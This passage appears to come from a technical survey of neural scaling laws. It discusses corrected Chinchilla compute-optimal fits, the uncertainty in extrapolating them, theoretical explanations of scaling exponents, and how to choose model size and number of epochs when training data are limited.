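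| Besiroglu and colleagues | C^0.51 and C^0.49 | 73 billion weights, 1.3 trillion tokens | 49 times |

The corrected fit agrees with the size that Hoffmann and colleagues chose using two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that when α and β are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per weight barely changes with compute. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight comes from this.

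The best ratio of tokens to weights is hard to measure because the loss changes very little near it. According to the corrected formula, training 41 billion weights instead of 73 billion on the same compute budget raises the loss by only 0.003. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gets about 36 tokens per weight from the same Chinchilla data by fixing the exponents in advance. In the fits by Videau and colleagues, the best ratio falls as compute grows on one set of runs and rises on the other.

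Extrapolation is even less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other parameter values that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. The resulting predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss well beyond the observed range differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation of the fit explains only part of this spread. On synthetic data, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

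The 20-token rule also minimises only training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because it takes less compute to run.

### Where the exponents might come from

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) assume in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that the inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, the target is smooth and the labels contain no noise. When data are the bottleneck, the n examples divide the surface into regions whose width shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the network is roughly linear in each region, the error falls as n^(−4/d). When the network's size W is the bottleneck, the error falls as W^(−4/d), which is also the approximation rate for targets of smoothness 2 at fixed depth.

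Under the 4/d rule, an exponent of 0.35 would correspond to d ≈ 11, but this is only a conversion, since nobody has shown that text lies on such a surface. In the experiments by Bahri and colleagues, student networks trained on a teacher network followed the rule, but the relationship was less clear for image classifiers on standard datasets.

When a small network has plentiful data, so that its size is the bottleneck, the loss approaches its limit as 1/n, whatever the data or architecture. When a very wide network has limited data, the loss approaches its limit as 1/width. Bahri and colleagues observed both rates in deep networks. The 1/n rate is the classical one for a fixed architecture, but the Chinchilla formula omits it and uses the exponent β for networks of every size.

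Linear models give a more complete account. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of infinitely many features, where feature k has variance k^(−b) and contributes k^(−a) to the variance of the target. The model has W weights and receives only W random combinations of the features as input, so the target is always outside the class.

- **Size.** A model with W weights can capture about the W strongest features. The others contribute the sum of k^(−a) over k > W, which is of order W^(−(a−1)).
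- **Data.** Gradient descent learns a feature at a speed proportional to its variance. After one pass over n examples it has learned about n^(1/b) features, and the others contribute about n^(−(a−1)/b).

The sum has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, with α = a − 1 and β = (a − 1)/b. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) proves rates of this kind for a target with random coefficients, which corresponds to a = b. It also explains why the sum has no term that grows with W. The variance does grow with W, but a single pass of stochastic gradient descent keeps it smaller than the other two terms.

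The total variance of the features has to be finite, so b must be greater than 1 and α greater than β. The original Chinchilla fit satisfies this, with b ≈ 1.19. The corrected fit gives b ≈ 0.95, which is just below 1, but the difference is within the statistical error. These models also use fixed features, whereas real networks learn theirs.

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* that the exponents do not always take this simple form. In their model, also trained with one pass, the rule for the best size depends on how complex the data and the target are. They identify four main phases, whose boundaries depend on the relative importance of model capacity, optimiser noise and the way the model embeds the features.

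With noiseless labels, training a linear model to convergence uses the data better than a single pass. In the setting studied by Bahri and colleagues, the error of a large model falls as n^(−(a−1)) with training to convergence, compared with n^(−(a−1)/b) with a single pass. For a = b = 1.35, the exponent rises from 0.26 to 0.35. But repeated passes can also lead the model to fit peculiarities of the sample.

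### When the data run out

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by 3% and the compute used for training grows fourfold. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, for as many passes as was useful. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, there was a best model size, as in the classical theory. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size.

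When Kim and colleagues also tuned the weight decay, there was no longer a best size, and the loss fell steadily up to 1.4 billion weights. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Similarly, the best penalty removes the double-descent peak in Hastie and colleagues' linear model. The gain from size was limited, however. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 as the model grows, and an average of three separately trained models with 300 million weights each had a lower loss.

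Other researchers have added an overfitting term to the Chinchilla formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes (or epochs) over the same text. Their simplest extra term is

P × (epochs − 1) × W/n,

where n now counts only unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. Apart from the factor for epochs, this is the classical estimation error. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

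They then used each formula to choose a model and trained it. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2·10¹⁹ operations. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Weights | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeated tokens as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| An earlier formula with diminishing returns from repetition | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
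| Chinchilla plus an overfitting term | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With fixed data and compute, a penalty on large models leads to a larger model. The product of weights and epochs is also fixed, so a smaller model would need more epochs and the penalty would not shrink. Here it was better to use the compute for more weights than for more passes over the data.

The earlier formula comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to that paper's baseline, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs rather than the paper's own. The baseline explained 71% of the variation among the single-pass runs, and refitting it raised that share to 99%.

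Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each model trained on repeated data with one of the same size trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition was proportional to ((epochs − 1) × W/n)^1.07, which is again nearly linear in W/n. The second epoch helped almost as much as fresh data, but later ones helped less.

From these measurements they calculated the best model for a fixed supply of text. With 500 million unique tokens, it has 164 million weights and trains for 5.3 epochs. With a billion, it has 297 million weights and trains for 5.6 epochs. Within the range of sizes and epochs they studied, using more compute than this makes the predicted loss worse, however it is divided between weights and epochs. Doubling the data thus multiplies the best size by 1.8, compared with the factor of 1.7 that the classical rule gives if the approximation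 error falls as W^(−0.35).

Both overfitting terms are zero for a single pass over the data, however large the model. This probably underestimates overfitting in very large models, as the five excluded Chinchilla runs suggest. Kim and colleagues also note that Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted an earlier scaling law in 2020, saw the loss rise with model size on a fixed amount of data after only one pass.

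Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, extended the linear theory to repeated passes over the data. They predict that the single-pass formula stops holding when the model size it gives is comparable to the number of unique examples. In their theory, when W = n and the labels are noiseless, the loss eventually rises with further training because the model's predictions depend increasingly on its random features. Averaging several models reduces this variance. In their experiments with 100 million tokens, averaging four language models gave a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide as each, for the same compute.

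Studies of other kinds of data disagree about whether an oversized model does harm. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained networks of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and recorded the lowest validation loss during each run, so their results allow for early stopping. With 60,000 images, the best network had about 250,000 weights. Their formula includes an overfitting term of the form W^γ/n^δ, and in 16 of 18 tests on images, physics simulations and text, it predicted held-out runs better than any existing formula they tried. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) found no such harm in models trained on particle-physics data with early stopping. Their loss levelled off above a threshold size that grew roughly as the square root of the amount of data.
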